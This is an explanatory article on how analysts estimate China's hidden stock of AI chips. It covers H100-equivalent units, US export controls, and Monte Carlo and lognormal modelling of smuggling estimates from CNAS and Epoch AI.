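# Estimating a country's AI computing stock when it cannot be observed

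## What is being estimated, and why can nobody count it?

A country's AI compute stock is the total computing capacity of the AI chips it holds at a given date. Governments and researchers want the figure because computing capacity limits how large an AI model a country's companies can train and how many users they can serve with it. Most of the interest is in China. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to Chinese buyers since 2022, and judging how well the restrictions work requires some idea of how much computing power China has despite them. No public register records who has which chips. Part of China's supply was smuggled in, and Chinese firms rent another part that is located in other countries. Analysts therefore publish a best guess with a range around it.

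### Chips, stocks and a common unit

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training an AI model or in running it for users (inference). The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. Epoch AI, a research institute that supplies much of the data in this field, counts only the main chips for data centres. It leaves out the chips in self-driving cars, as well as gaming cards, which some AI practitioners use.

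A stock is the amount that exists on a certain day, while a flow is the amount that arrives over a period, usually a year. Confusing them causes larger errors with AI chips than with most goods because the flow grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If sales tripled every year, the latest year would make up about two thirds of everything ever sold, so a stock figure is out of date within months. A stock should also shrink as chips fail or owners switch them off. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years, but the published totals for China mostly add up arrivals without subtracting chips no longer in use.

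Adding old and new chips together requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on numbers stored at low precision) by that of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023 and 2024. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit rating instead.

Take the H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market. Its rating is about 15% of an H100's, so one H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s, which come to 223,658 H100e. (The long strings of digits come out of a model; nobody counted to the last chip.) The same article has China buying 116,423 H800s, an earlier export model that counts one for one. By number of chips the H20 purchases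 were thirteen times as large, and by computing capacity less than twice. The conversion rates that these sources use, some of them worked out from their chip counts, vary widely:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

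H100e measures only rated arithmetic speed. What a chip can do also depends on its memory and software, and the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that, according to ChinaTalk, it arguably beats the H100 at inference. H100e therefore understates China's capacity to serve models to users with its H20s. It may overstate what Huawei's chips can do, which outsiders have had little chance to test in practice.

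### Located in China, owned by China, or used by China

"China's compute" can mean the chips in China, the chips Chinese companies own, or the chips they can use. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large, publicly known AI clusters (groups of chips on one site), a cluster's location determines neither who owns it nor who can use it.

One of the largest clusters that ChinaTalk considers is in Johor, Malaysia, and involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle. The cluster greatly increases the compute ByteDance can use, but it does not count toward the chips located in China. Insofar as ByteDance rents the capacity, it does not count toward the compute Chinese companies own either, because Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company.

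Published figures differ in which of these they measure. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out rented compute and do not track where chips are, while its separate estimate of smuggling covers chips that physically reached China. ChinaTalk's national total includes rented capacity abroad, which it puts at two fifths of China's AI compute. National figures for location or ownership can sum to a world total, because each chip has one location and Epoch AI assigns it to one owner. Adding up access across countries can count the same chips twice, because a data centre in Malaysia can rent to Chinese customers one month and American customers the next.

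### Why sellers' accounts work for the United States

For American companies, most of the information comes from chip sellers. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and gives considerable detail about which products earned it. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, then divides each share by an estimated price to estimate how many of each were sold. Outsiders could check the results in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model had 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low, which are small errors for this kind of estimate.

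A second step assigns the chips to owners. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's part of that. Epoch AI compares these shares with the companies' own reported investment. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of Nvidia's sales, about 11%, chips would have taken up a shrinking part of its fast-growing investment budget in 2025. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%. The results cover chips that American companies own in any country. A sizeable remainder, listed as "Other", belongs to smaller cloud firms, state-backed projects and laboratories that nobody has sorted by country.

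### The export controls

The same method reaches only part of the way into China, because American export controls determine which sales Nvidia can make there and record as Chinese. These are the dates that matter:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which ends sales of the A800 and H800.
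- April 2025: the Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop.
- July 2025: the United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself.
- January 2026: BIS, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.
- November 2026: BIS controls remote access for the first time, by requiring licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent substantial capacity to Chinese firms.

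The last rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip capacity. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that this equals about 800 H100s and that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

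### Four parts, four degrees of visibility

China's usable compute comes from legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and remote access. Dividing the top of ChinaTalk's 90% range for each source by the bottom gives a rough measure of how well analysts know its size.

The top of the range for legal imports is about 1.4 times the bottom. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so its revenue from them is Chinese revenue. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts H20 sales at almost $18 billion, or about 1.5 million chips at around $12,000 each, in line with ChinaTalk's count. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before October 2022 and China's share has to be inferred.

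The high estimate for domestic chips is about twice the low one. Epoch AI takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts and bases its figures for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, on the company's annual report. Several other Chinese designers plan to list their shares, and their prospectuses should narrow the range. Much of the uncertainty is in the conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e).

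Smuggled chips have a ratio of about seven. Nobody reports them as Chinese purchases. Nvidia records each one once, as a sale to its first buyer outside China, so an estimate of smuggling moves chips from one country's total to another's without changing the world total. The only direct counts come from court cases and investigative journalism, which cover only the smuggling that somebody found. The number to add for undetected chips depends on the assumed detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that has come to public notice.

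The high estimate for remote access is three times the low one, a narrower range than the one for smuggling, although ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". The width of such ranges depends on the limits the analyst chose to enter. Cloud companies know who their customers are but have had no duty to publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. The November 2026 rule may bring better evidence, since BIS expects exporters to keep records of foreign data centres' checks on their customers, but those records will be in company files.

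Chinese authorities publish their own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that data released at a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops (788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second) in June 2025. That would equal nearly 800,000 H100s, each of which performs about one quadrillion operations per second. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited an official speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of the same year. Either the stock doubled in six months or the two figures count different things. Outsiders can't tell which from the totals alone, because they don't show the chip models or whether smuggled chips are included.

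### Why a list of data centres gives only a floor

One could also try to list the data centres themselves, as Epoch AI has done. Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes searching the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", extracting candidates from the articles with a language model, adding existing lists of supercomputers, and then looking up each site's chips, owner and location by hand. A cluster that opened after 2024 needs at least 1,000 H100e to be included, so smaller ones are left out, however many there are.

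In March 2025 the listed clusters came to 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the list covers 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, which would make the true national totals five to ten times the listed ones. For China that gives 550,000 to 1.1 million H100e. This scaling holds only if the list is as complete for China as for other countries, and the evidence on this conflicts. Epoch AI finds that the list covers 10 to 20% of Chinese capacity as estimated by IDC, a market research firm, but only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. It calls its coverage of Chinese companies particularly poor.

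National shares may be more accurate than totals if the list's coverage is similar across countries. About 75% of the listed capacity is in the United States and 15% is in China, and the researchers checked these shares against other data. But in the same list, China's share rises to about 40% in early 2022, and they could not tell whether this was a real trend or a result of sparse coverage.

Publicity can reduce the available evidence. After reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American think tanks were studying them, Epoch AI removed the names of Chinese systems from its public data and rounded their figures to protect its sources.

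The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses the list but warns that the Chinese data cover verified systems and "should be interpreted as lower-bound estimates". In its series, listed Chinese capacity was 349 quintillion operations per second in December 2024, had no entries for the next six months, and was 359 in July 2025. That is a rise of 3%, while the American figure rose by half. But Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025 alone. At about $11,400 each, the price Epoch AI uses for that year, that is some 400,000 chips, or 60,000 H100e. Together they can perform at least 60 quintillion operations per second, six times the increase on the list. Some of those chips may not have been installed by July, but the small rise in the Chinese figure probably reflects a drop in disclosure much more than a pause in buying.

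### The vocabulary of the estimates

Since nobody can count the hidden parts, analysts describe each uncertain quantity with a probability distribution, which gives how likely each possible value is. For example, Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for the average price of an H20 in 2024, centred on about $12,200.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines many such distributions. The computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the resulting total, and repeats the process; ChinaTalk's simulation of smuggling did this 200,000 times. The totals form a new distribution.

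The median is the value that half of the simulated totals fall below. It is usually the headline figure, as with ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China.

A 90% credible interval covers the middle 90% of the simulated totals, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI calls this range a confidence interval. The range reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst built into the model.

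## How does a simulation turn uncertain inputs into an estimate?

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers brought into China in 2024, but journalists have counted some of the sellers there, and a few sellers have told them how much they sold. An analyst can turn this partial knowledge into a range for the total by writing the total as a formula, giving each input a distribution, and running a Monte Carlo simulation. Laboratories use the same technique, and JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international committee's guide to reporting measurements, covers its use for formulas with any number of inputs and one output.

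Much of the later work on chip smuggling starts from one such simulation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This figure counts chips of different models, so it is not in H100e. Epoch AI converts its version of the estimate, 136,000 chips, to 103,000 H100e. The converted figure is lower because about a third of the chips are older A100s.

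### The formula

The CNAS model covers two smuggling routes, and the paper's appendix on method gives a separate formula for each. One formula multiplies the number of sellers by the volume per seller, which is how Epoch AI describes the whole model.

- Seller route: chips = sellers in China × chips per seller per year
- Cloud route: chips = cloud companies acting as fronts × chips each one buys per year × share that goes on to China

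Grunewald and Fist give a 75% chance that only the seller route operated on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that both did. The remaining 5% or so covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they model as noise spread over many possible outcomes. A simulation can apply these weights by first drawing which case holds in each run. In about three-quarters of runs, only the seller route operates, and the total is the number of sellers times the volume per seller. Because the seller route is part of 95% of runs, calculating that product by hand roughly approximates the published answer.

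### From a range to a distribution

To draw a value for the number of sellers, the computer needs a probability for each possible value. The analyst usually starts with a low figure, a high figure and a probability that the true number lies between them. Grunewald and Fist started from about 70 sellers and thought the true number could be half or double that. They put it between 38 and 150 with 90% probability.

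A lognormal distribution suits "half or double" because that range is defined by ratios. On an ordinary scale, 38 is much closer to 75 than 150 is, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal ratios, 75 lies in the middle. With a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the number of sellers follows a bell curve. The distribution also rules out negative numbers of sellers, which a bell curve for the number itself would allow.

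Two figures define the curve, and both follow from the ends of the range. The centre is the geometric mean, the square root of the low end times the high end:

centre = √(38 × 150) = 75.5 sellers

This is the distribution's median. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle on either side, so the two ends of a 90% range are 3.29 standard deviations apart:

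spread = ln(150 ÷ 38) ÷ 3.29 = 0.417

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% range the divisor is 3.92, because the ends lie 1.96 standard deviations from the middle.

For volume, Grunewald and Fist assume that the average seller moves between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The calculation needs only the ends of the range and the probability that the true value falls between them. The CNAS appendix doesn't give that probability, but Epoch AI, which reuses the range, treats it as 95%. With that probability, the centre is √(204 × 12,000), or about 1,565 chips a year, and the spread is 1.039.

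### Draw, multiply, repeat

Once both distributions are set, the computer can draw values from them. The five runs below are made up for illustration, but each value is a plausible draw.

| Run | Sellers | Chips per seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 681 | 63,333 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,138 | 102,624 |
| 3 | 79 | 8,256 | 652,224 |
| 4 | 67 | 329 | 22,043 |
| 5 | 125 | 1,736 | 217,000 |

The median total of these five runs is 102,624. The average is about 211,000, twice as much, because of the single large total in run 3. That run has an ordinary number of sellers, but its total is large because the draw for volume was high. The total in run 4 is small because its draw for volume was low.

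A real simulation has thousands of rows instead of five, enough to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles as well as the median. The analyst can calculate other figures from the same column, such as the share of runs above 100,000 chips.

### The same product by hand

A simulation is unnecessary when a formula only multiplies independent lognormal inputs. The logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, and the logarithm of the product is the sum of those logarithms. A sum of independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, so the product is lognormal. Its median is the product of the input medians. The standard deviation of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of the variances of the inputs' logarithms.

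| | Range | Centre | Spread | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 38–150 (90%) | 75.5 | 0.417 | 0.174 |
| Chips per seller per year | 204–12,000 (95%) | 1,565 | 1.039 | 1.080 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 1.120 | 1.255 |

The ends of the 90% range lie 1.645 × 1.120 = 1.84 above and below the middle on the logarithmic scale. This corresponds to a ratio of e^1.84, or about 6.3. Dividing and multiplying the median by this ratio gives a range of about 19,000 to 750,000 chips. Epoch AI lists 136,000 chips for the CNAS model, with a range of 17,000 to 772,000.

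Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together would have given a much wider range, from 7,752 to 1.8 million. Those totals require both inputs to be extreme in the same direction, which rarely happens when the inputs are independent. The chance that both fall below their low ends is 5% times 2.5%, or one in 800.

This range assumes that the two inputs are independent. If strong demand in China brought in more sellers and also raised what each one sold, the inputs would rise together. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would widen the range to about 14,000 to 1 million. If new sellers mostly took customers from old ones, a correlation of −0.5 would narrow it to about 27,000 to 520,000. The median stays at 118,000 in every case, so an analyst who reports only the median doesn't need to estimate the correlation.

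### Why the long tail is on the right

The range of 19,000 to 750,000 chips is lopsided, with its lower end about 100,000 below the median of 118,000 and its upper end more than 600,000 above it. This happens whenever an estimate multiplies inputs that could each be off by some factor. An error of a factor of two is equally likely in either direction, but halving 118,000 removes 59,000 chips, while doubling it adds 118,000. Each additional uncertain input stretches the upper side more than the lower one. Epoch AI gives this as the reason its own estimate from seller data has a "fat right tail".

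The long tail raises the mean of the hand-worked product to about 221,000 chips, nearly twice the median, and a newspaper could correctly report either one as the "best estimate". The true total is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the better choice when the harm from smuggling grows in proportion to the number of chips, because it accounts for the small chance of a very large total. Most studies of Chinese compute use the median as their headline figure.

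The share of totals above a threshold needs the same care. In the hand calculation, about 56% of totals exceed 100,000 chips, so Grunewald and Fist are about right when they write in their appendix that smuggling "more likely than not" exceeded that number. Earlier in the paper, they write that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips" were involved. They base that claim on the press reports as a whole, but the simulation does not support wording that strong.

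### Which input makes the range wide

Variances add, so each input's share of the total variance measures its contribution to the uncertainty. Volume per seller accounts for 1.080 of the total of 1.255, or about 86%, and the number of sellers for the other 14%.

If the number of sellers were known to be exactly 75, the range for the total would shrink only slightly, from 19,000–750,000 chips to about 21,000–650,000. If the average volume per seller were known to be exactly 1,565 chips, the range would shrink to about 59,000–235,000. Counting advertisements on Chinese websites is much easier than finding out how many chips the sellers ship in a year, so the evidence is best for the number of sellers, the input that contributes least to the uncertainty.

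The shares of the variance depend on the probability the analyst attaches to each range. If 204 to 12,000 were a 90% range instead of a 95% one, its spread would rise to 1.24. The range for the total would become about 14,000 to 1 million chips, and volume's share of the variance would reach 90%, without any new evidence about smuggling. A paper that publishes the ends of a range without the probability has therefore not fully specified its model, even if the ends are well sourced.

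### One average volume, or one volume for each seller?

The hand calculation draws one average volume in each run and applies it to every seller. In run 3 above, the 79 sellers moved an average of 8,256 chips each, as if the whole market had had an excellent year. An analyst could instead draw a separate volume for each seller. Some volumes would be high and others low, and most of the differences would cancel in the sum.

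With separate draws from the same distribution, the 90% range narrows to roughly 100,000 to 420,000, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the number of sellers. The median rises to around 200,000, because almost every run now includes a few very large sellers, which only a few runs did before. The mean remains 221,000.

The right version depends on whether the range of 204 to 12,000 describes differences between sellers or uncertainty about their average. If it describes differences between sellers, a separate draw for each makes sense, since a market always has large and small firms. If it describes uncertainty about the average, a single draw for all sellers is right, because an error in the average affects every seller. The reports behind the range reflect both. They record individual deals of very different sizes, and journalists are more likely to hear of the big ones, which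 would bias every seller's figure in the same direction. Epoch AI considers the range that results from a single draw unrealistically wide and the range from separate draws unrealistically narrow. Its own model combines variation that all sellers share with variation particular to each, which gives a range between the two.

### Adding the cloud route

The hand-worked median of 118,000 is about 20,000 below the published 140,000, and the cloud route can account for the gap. For that route, Grunewald and Fist assume that 1 to 10 cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. The geometric means are about 3 companies and 32,000 chips each. If two thirds of the chips go to China, the route supplies about 67,000 chips in a typical year when it operates.

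It operates alongside the seller route in 20% of the runs. The CNAS appendix gives no probabilities for these three ranges either. If they are 90% ranges, combining the cases by their weights, without the 5% of noise, gives a median close to 140,000 chips and a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI gives the same range when it rounds the CNAS result. This agreement makes the account of the model plausible but doesn't confirm it, because other readings of the ranges might give similar totals.

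The cloud route adds little to the median, mainly because of its low weight rather than its size. In runs where both routes operate, the median total is more than 200,000 chips. If the authors had given that case a probability of 60% instead of 20%, the headline estimate would have been considerably higher. They set the weights by judgement, based on public reporting that was overwhelmingly about sellers. Journalists can interview sellers more easily than cloud companies with something to hide, so the share of press coverage is weak evidence about the share of chips.

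### What more draws can and cannot do

Two people who use the same simulation get slightly different answers, because the computer draws different random values each time. More runs reduce this sampling noise. With 1,000 runs of the seller route, the median is typically off by about 5,000 chips, or 4%. With 100,000 runs, the error falls to about 500 chips, because a hundred times as many runs make the noise ten times smaller. The ends of the range need more runs than the median, because few totals fall near them. With 1,000 runs, the upper end is typically off by more than 50,000 chips.

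More runs would not narrow the range. A billion runs would still put the total between roughly 19,000 and 750,000, with the two ends calculated more precisely. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the average seller ships, and drawing more samples from the analyst's distribution for that quantity adds no information about it. ChinaTalk's 200,000 runs are ample for calculating the range that follows from its assumptions, but they are not evidence for those assumptions.

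Every draw in the simulation also uses the same formula, so if many chips reached China by a route the formula leaves out, no draw would include them. Statisticians call this model uncertainty. Grunewald and Fist allow for it with their 5% of noise, which is a guess about how often frameworks like theirs fail.

### The 2023 model

An earlier model shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, simulated the same two routes two years before the CNAS paper, when there were hardly any cases to learn from. They imagined two operations to estimate what smugglers could achieve in 2025 if they tried to smuggle chips on a large scale.

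One operation had many small buyers, about three at each chip distributor (95% range 0.3 to 35), each buying about 100 chips a year (10 to 1,000). Its median was 1,500 chips, with a 95% range of 10 to 190,000. The other had about two cloud companies (0.4 to 14), each buying around 8,000 chips a year (1,000 to 60,000) and sending on 80% of them. Its median was 14,000 chips, with a range of 900 to 210,000. Both operations lost a small share of the chips on the way. For this share, the model used a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1, because a lognormal would sometimes give a share above 100%.

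Grunewald and Aird settled on a forecast of 5,500 chips (150 to 200,000) rather than either result, partly from a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks from a distance. The forecast still assumed that somebody attempted smuggling on that scale. For smuggling already happening in 2023, their best guess was in the hundreds of chips, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a shorter paper that builds on this work, also gives hundreds as the likely figure and the low thousands as plausible.

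In 2025, Grunewald and Fist restated their 2023 forecast as a 50% chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024, given a concerted effort. Their new median was eleven times as high. They kept the same routes and simulation method and mostly changed the inputs. By then journalists had reported dozens of sellers and single deals of 2,000 chips or more, so Grunewald and Fist replaced their guesses about hypothetical buyers with ranges based on those reports. They again warned that their approach focuses on the ways smuggling could succeed and so understates its difficulties. To account for this, they assigned probabilities to the routes, whereas in 2023 they had lowered the forecast by judgement.

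## How do analysts choose a range for something nobody has measured?

A simulation will run with any range an analyst enters, so its results are only as reliable as the reasons for choosing those ranges. Analysts of China's hidden compute have based their ranges on documented cases, research on other hidden activities, physical limits on production, and conflicting published estimates. Where these were not enough, they relied on judgement.

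Epoch AI's smuggling report of April 2026 combines several of these in its diversion estimate, which it builds from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Reduced to its main parts, the calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute that plausibly reached China × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

### Documented cases

Epoch AI compiled a table of twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s. The two largest make up nine tenths of the compute, and no court has ruled on either, so Epoch AI entered each as a range.

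The largest case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department alleges a "systematic scheme" to divert servers to customers in China. Prosecutors charged three people but not the company, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The trade publication Converge Digest reports that the indictment covers about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "most" of these servers went to China, and specifically that $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of spring 2025. Epoch AI interpreted "most" as a range from half to all of the $2.5 billion. A stricter analyst could have started the range at $510 million, which would lower its midpoint from 75% of the purchases to 60%.

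The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, so Epoch AI used a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China.

Converting the missing chips to H100e also required assuming that 80% of them were B200s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so 40,000 B200s and 10,000 chips of the H100's generation make 110,000 H100e. If all 50,000 chips had been of the H100's generation, the total would be 50,000 H100e.

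| Case | Alleged H100e | Share that reached China | H100e at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | half to all | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | none to all | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | all (a simplification) | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | about 190,000 |

The Megaspeed midpoint is a compromise between two possibilities, that the chips went to China or that Nvidia's count missed them. The true number could easily be close to one end of the range.

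### Working the estimate by hand

Epoch AI then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports. It assumes that reporting is 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%. This lowers the estimate from 190,000 H100e to about 152,000. Together, the discounts remove almost half of the alleged compute.

Dividing by the detection rate then adds the smuggling that nobody has noticed. If the 152,000 H100e are a quarter of the total, the total is about 610,000, not far from the 530,000 that Epoch AI publishes as the median of its diversion estimate. Other detection rates give very different totals:

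| Detection rate | Smuggled compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e, while raising it to 40% removes only about 230,000, because the rate is the divisor. The rate accounts for almost nine tenths of the variance in the logarithm of the hand-worked total, so better evidence about Supermicro or Megaspeed would narrow the range only a little.

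The report's main text gives this input a 90% range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The main text's median fits the footnote's range, since a lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 24.5%, while one with a range of 10% to 80% has a median of 28%.

The published results, however, match the main text. If every value within the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges is equally likely and the other inputs are lognormal, the hand calculation with detection at 10% to 80% gives a median of about 540,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. With detection at 10% to 60%, it gives a median of 620,000 and a range of 230,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's median is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simulation therefore probably used the wider detection range, though discounts on the smaller cases could also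 have lowered the result, and confirming the explanation would require the code.

The hand calculation can also be used to check Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e. Nearly a fifth of the diversion model's runs fall below that figure by this calculation, so the model alone supports less confidence. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, is similarly confident that its own count of diverted chips is too low, because it tallied only chips named in the documents and trade data it could find for a six-month window. An incomplete search shows that the total is higher than the count, but not by how much.

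### A detection rate from other crimes

Nobody has measured the share of chip smuggling that comes to light, so Epoch AI looked at measured detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers financial crime a closer match than drug smuggling, because noticing a shipment is easier than intercepting one, and a journalist or prosecutor can notice it years later.

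*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) derives the corporate figure from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, in 2002 over its role in the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them was fraud that normally stays hidden. By this comparison, about a third of frauds come to light in normal times.

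"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" presents its result as a lower bound on the hidden share, so the detected share is at most one third. If the extra scrutiny found only three quarters of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, for example, the normal detection rate would be 25%.

An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), used the same collapse to estimate the rate at one quarter. The change from a quarter to a third is modest for accounting research, but it lowers the total in the chip calculation by about 150,000 H100e, more than the whole discounted Supermicro case.

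Chip smuggling differs from both crimes in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn what they usually miss, but nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese data centres. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS has only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and an agreement with Washington limit its investigations inside China. But selling the chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise. Nearly all the chips also come from one manufacturer, which sometimes counts them at a customer's site, as it did at Megaspeed's.

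The fraud and tax rates are also shares of cases, while the chip calculation needs a share of computing capacity. The two shares can differ widely when a few cases make up most of the total. In *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of misstated company accounts, the largest 20% of detected misstatements account for 92% of the money. Similarly, two of the twelve cases in Epoch AI's table account for nine tenths of the compute.

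Suppose 100 smuggling operations exist and the 20 largest move 92% of the chips. Investigators who find 10 large operations and 10 small ones have found 20% of the operations and 47% of the chips. If they find 2 large ones and 18 small ones, they have still found 20% of the operations but only 11% of the chips. The hand calculation gives about 320,000 H100e in the first case and 1.4 million in the second.

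### Does catching a smuggler reveal past shipments?

Epoch AI argues that the detection rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit goods because an investigation that catches a repeat smuggler also uncovers their earlier shipments.

The two largest cases mostly support this. The indictment of the Supermicro employees goes back to purchases in 2024, well before the spring 2025 shipments for which prosecutors give a specific amount. Bloomberg's account of Megaspeed covers its imports since its founding in 2023. Investigators had company records to work from in both cases.

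The argument is weaker for the smaller cases. The table lists 2,400 chips for a broker who calls himself William, which is the size of one order he described to a journalist. Anything else he sold is missing. Several other entries also come from interviews, and an anonymous seller has no reason to share his sales records. These cases account for little of the known compute, so the argument still holds for most of what the table counts.

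The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that known smugglers handled, multiplied by the share of their shipments that investigators have traced. If known smugglers handled 30% of the total and investigators have traced 90% of their shipments, the detection rate is 27%. Better records on those smugglers could raise it to 30% at most, because they would not cover smugglers whom nobody has identified. An analyst who chose a rate near 80% would have to believe that nearly all the large operations have already been discovered.

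Epoch AI also notes a long gap between when BIS stopped certain Supermicro shipments and when the public learned of the allegations. It estimates that about three quarters of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025, so much of it had been in China for less than a year when the report came out. Investigations of those shipments may still be secret. This favours a rate in the lower part of the range for now, even if most of the smuggling eventually comes to light.

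### Inputs that rise and fall together

Besides choosing a range for each input, the analyst must decide whether the inputs vary independently. The previous section showed how much the 2024 range narrows when each seller in China has its own volume instead of sharing one average.

Epoch AI's resale estimate, which uses evidence about sellers, treats their volumes as partly correlated. In each run, the model draws one market-wide shock that raises or lowers every seller's volume, then a separate variation for each seller. The shock represents things that affect everyone, such as a chip shortage or a police campaign, and reporting errors that would make all the volumes too high or too low. The separate variation represents the difference between a trader with a few boxes and a large firm.

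The table below applies the idea to the CNAS inputs for 2024. The even split in the middle row is an illustration.

| Share of the variation common to all sellers | Median (chips) | 90% range (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 118,000 | 19,000–750,000 |
| Half | 155,000 | 38,000–630,000 |
| None | 200,000 | 100,000–420,000 |

Analysts also have to judge how much of the variation sellers share, because no survey has measured it. This judgement changes the lower end of the range by a factor of five.

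Epoch AI's model splits 2025 into the months before, during and after the American ban on the H20. If the model made a separate random draw for each period, a high draw in one would often offset a low draw in another, and the estimate for 2025 would look more certain than the one for 2024 only because the year had been split. To prevent this, the model multiplies the estimates for all three periods by one shared random factor, which lies between about 0.44 and 2.3 in 90% of runs. Epoch AI chose the factor's range so that the uncertainty for 2025 matched that for 2024.

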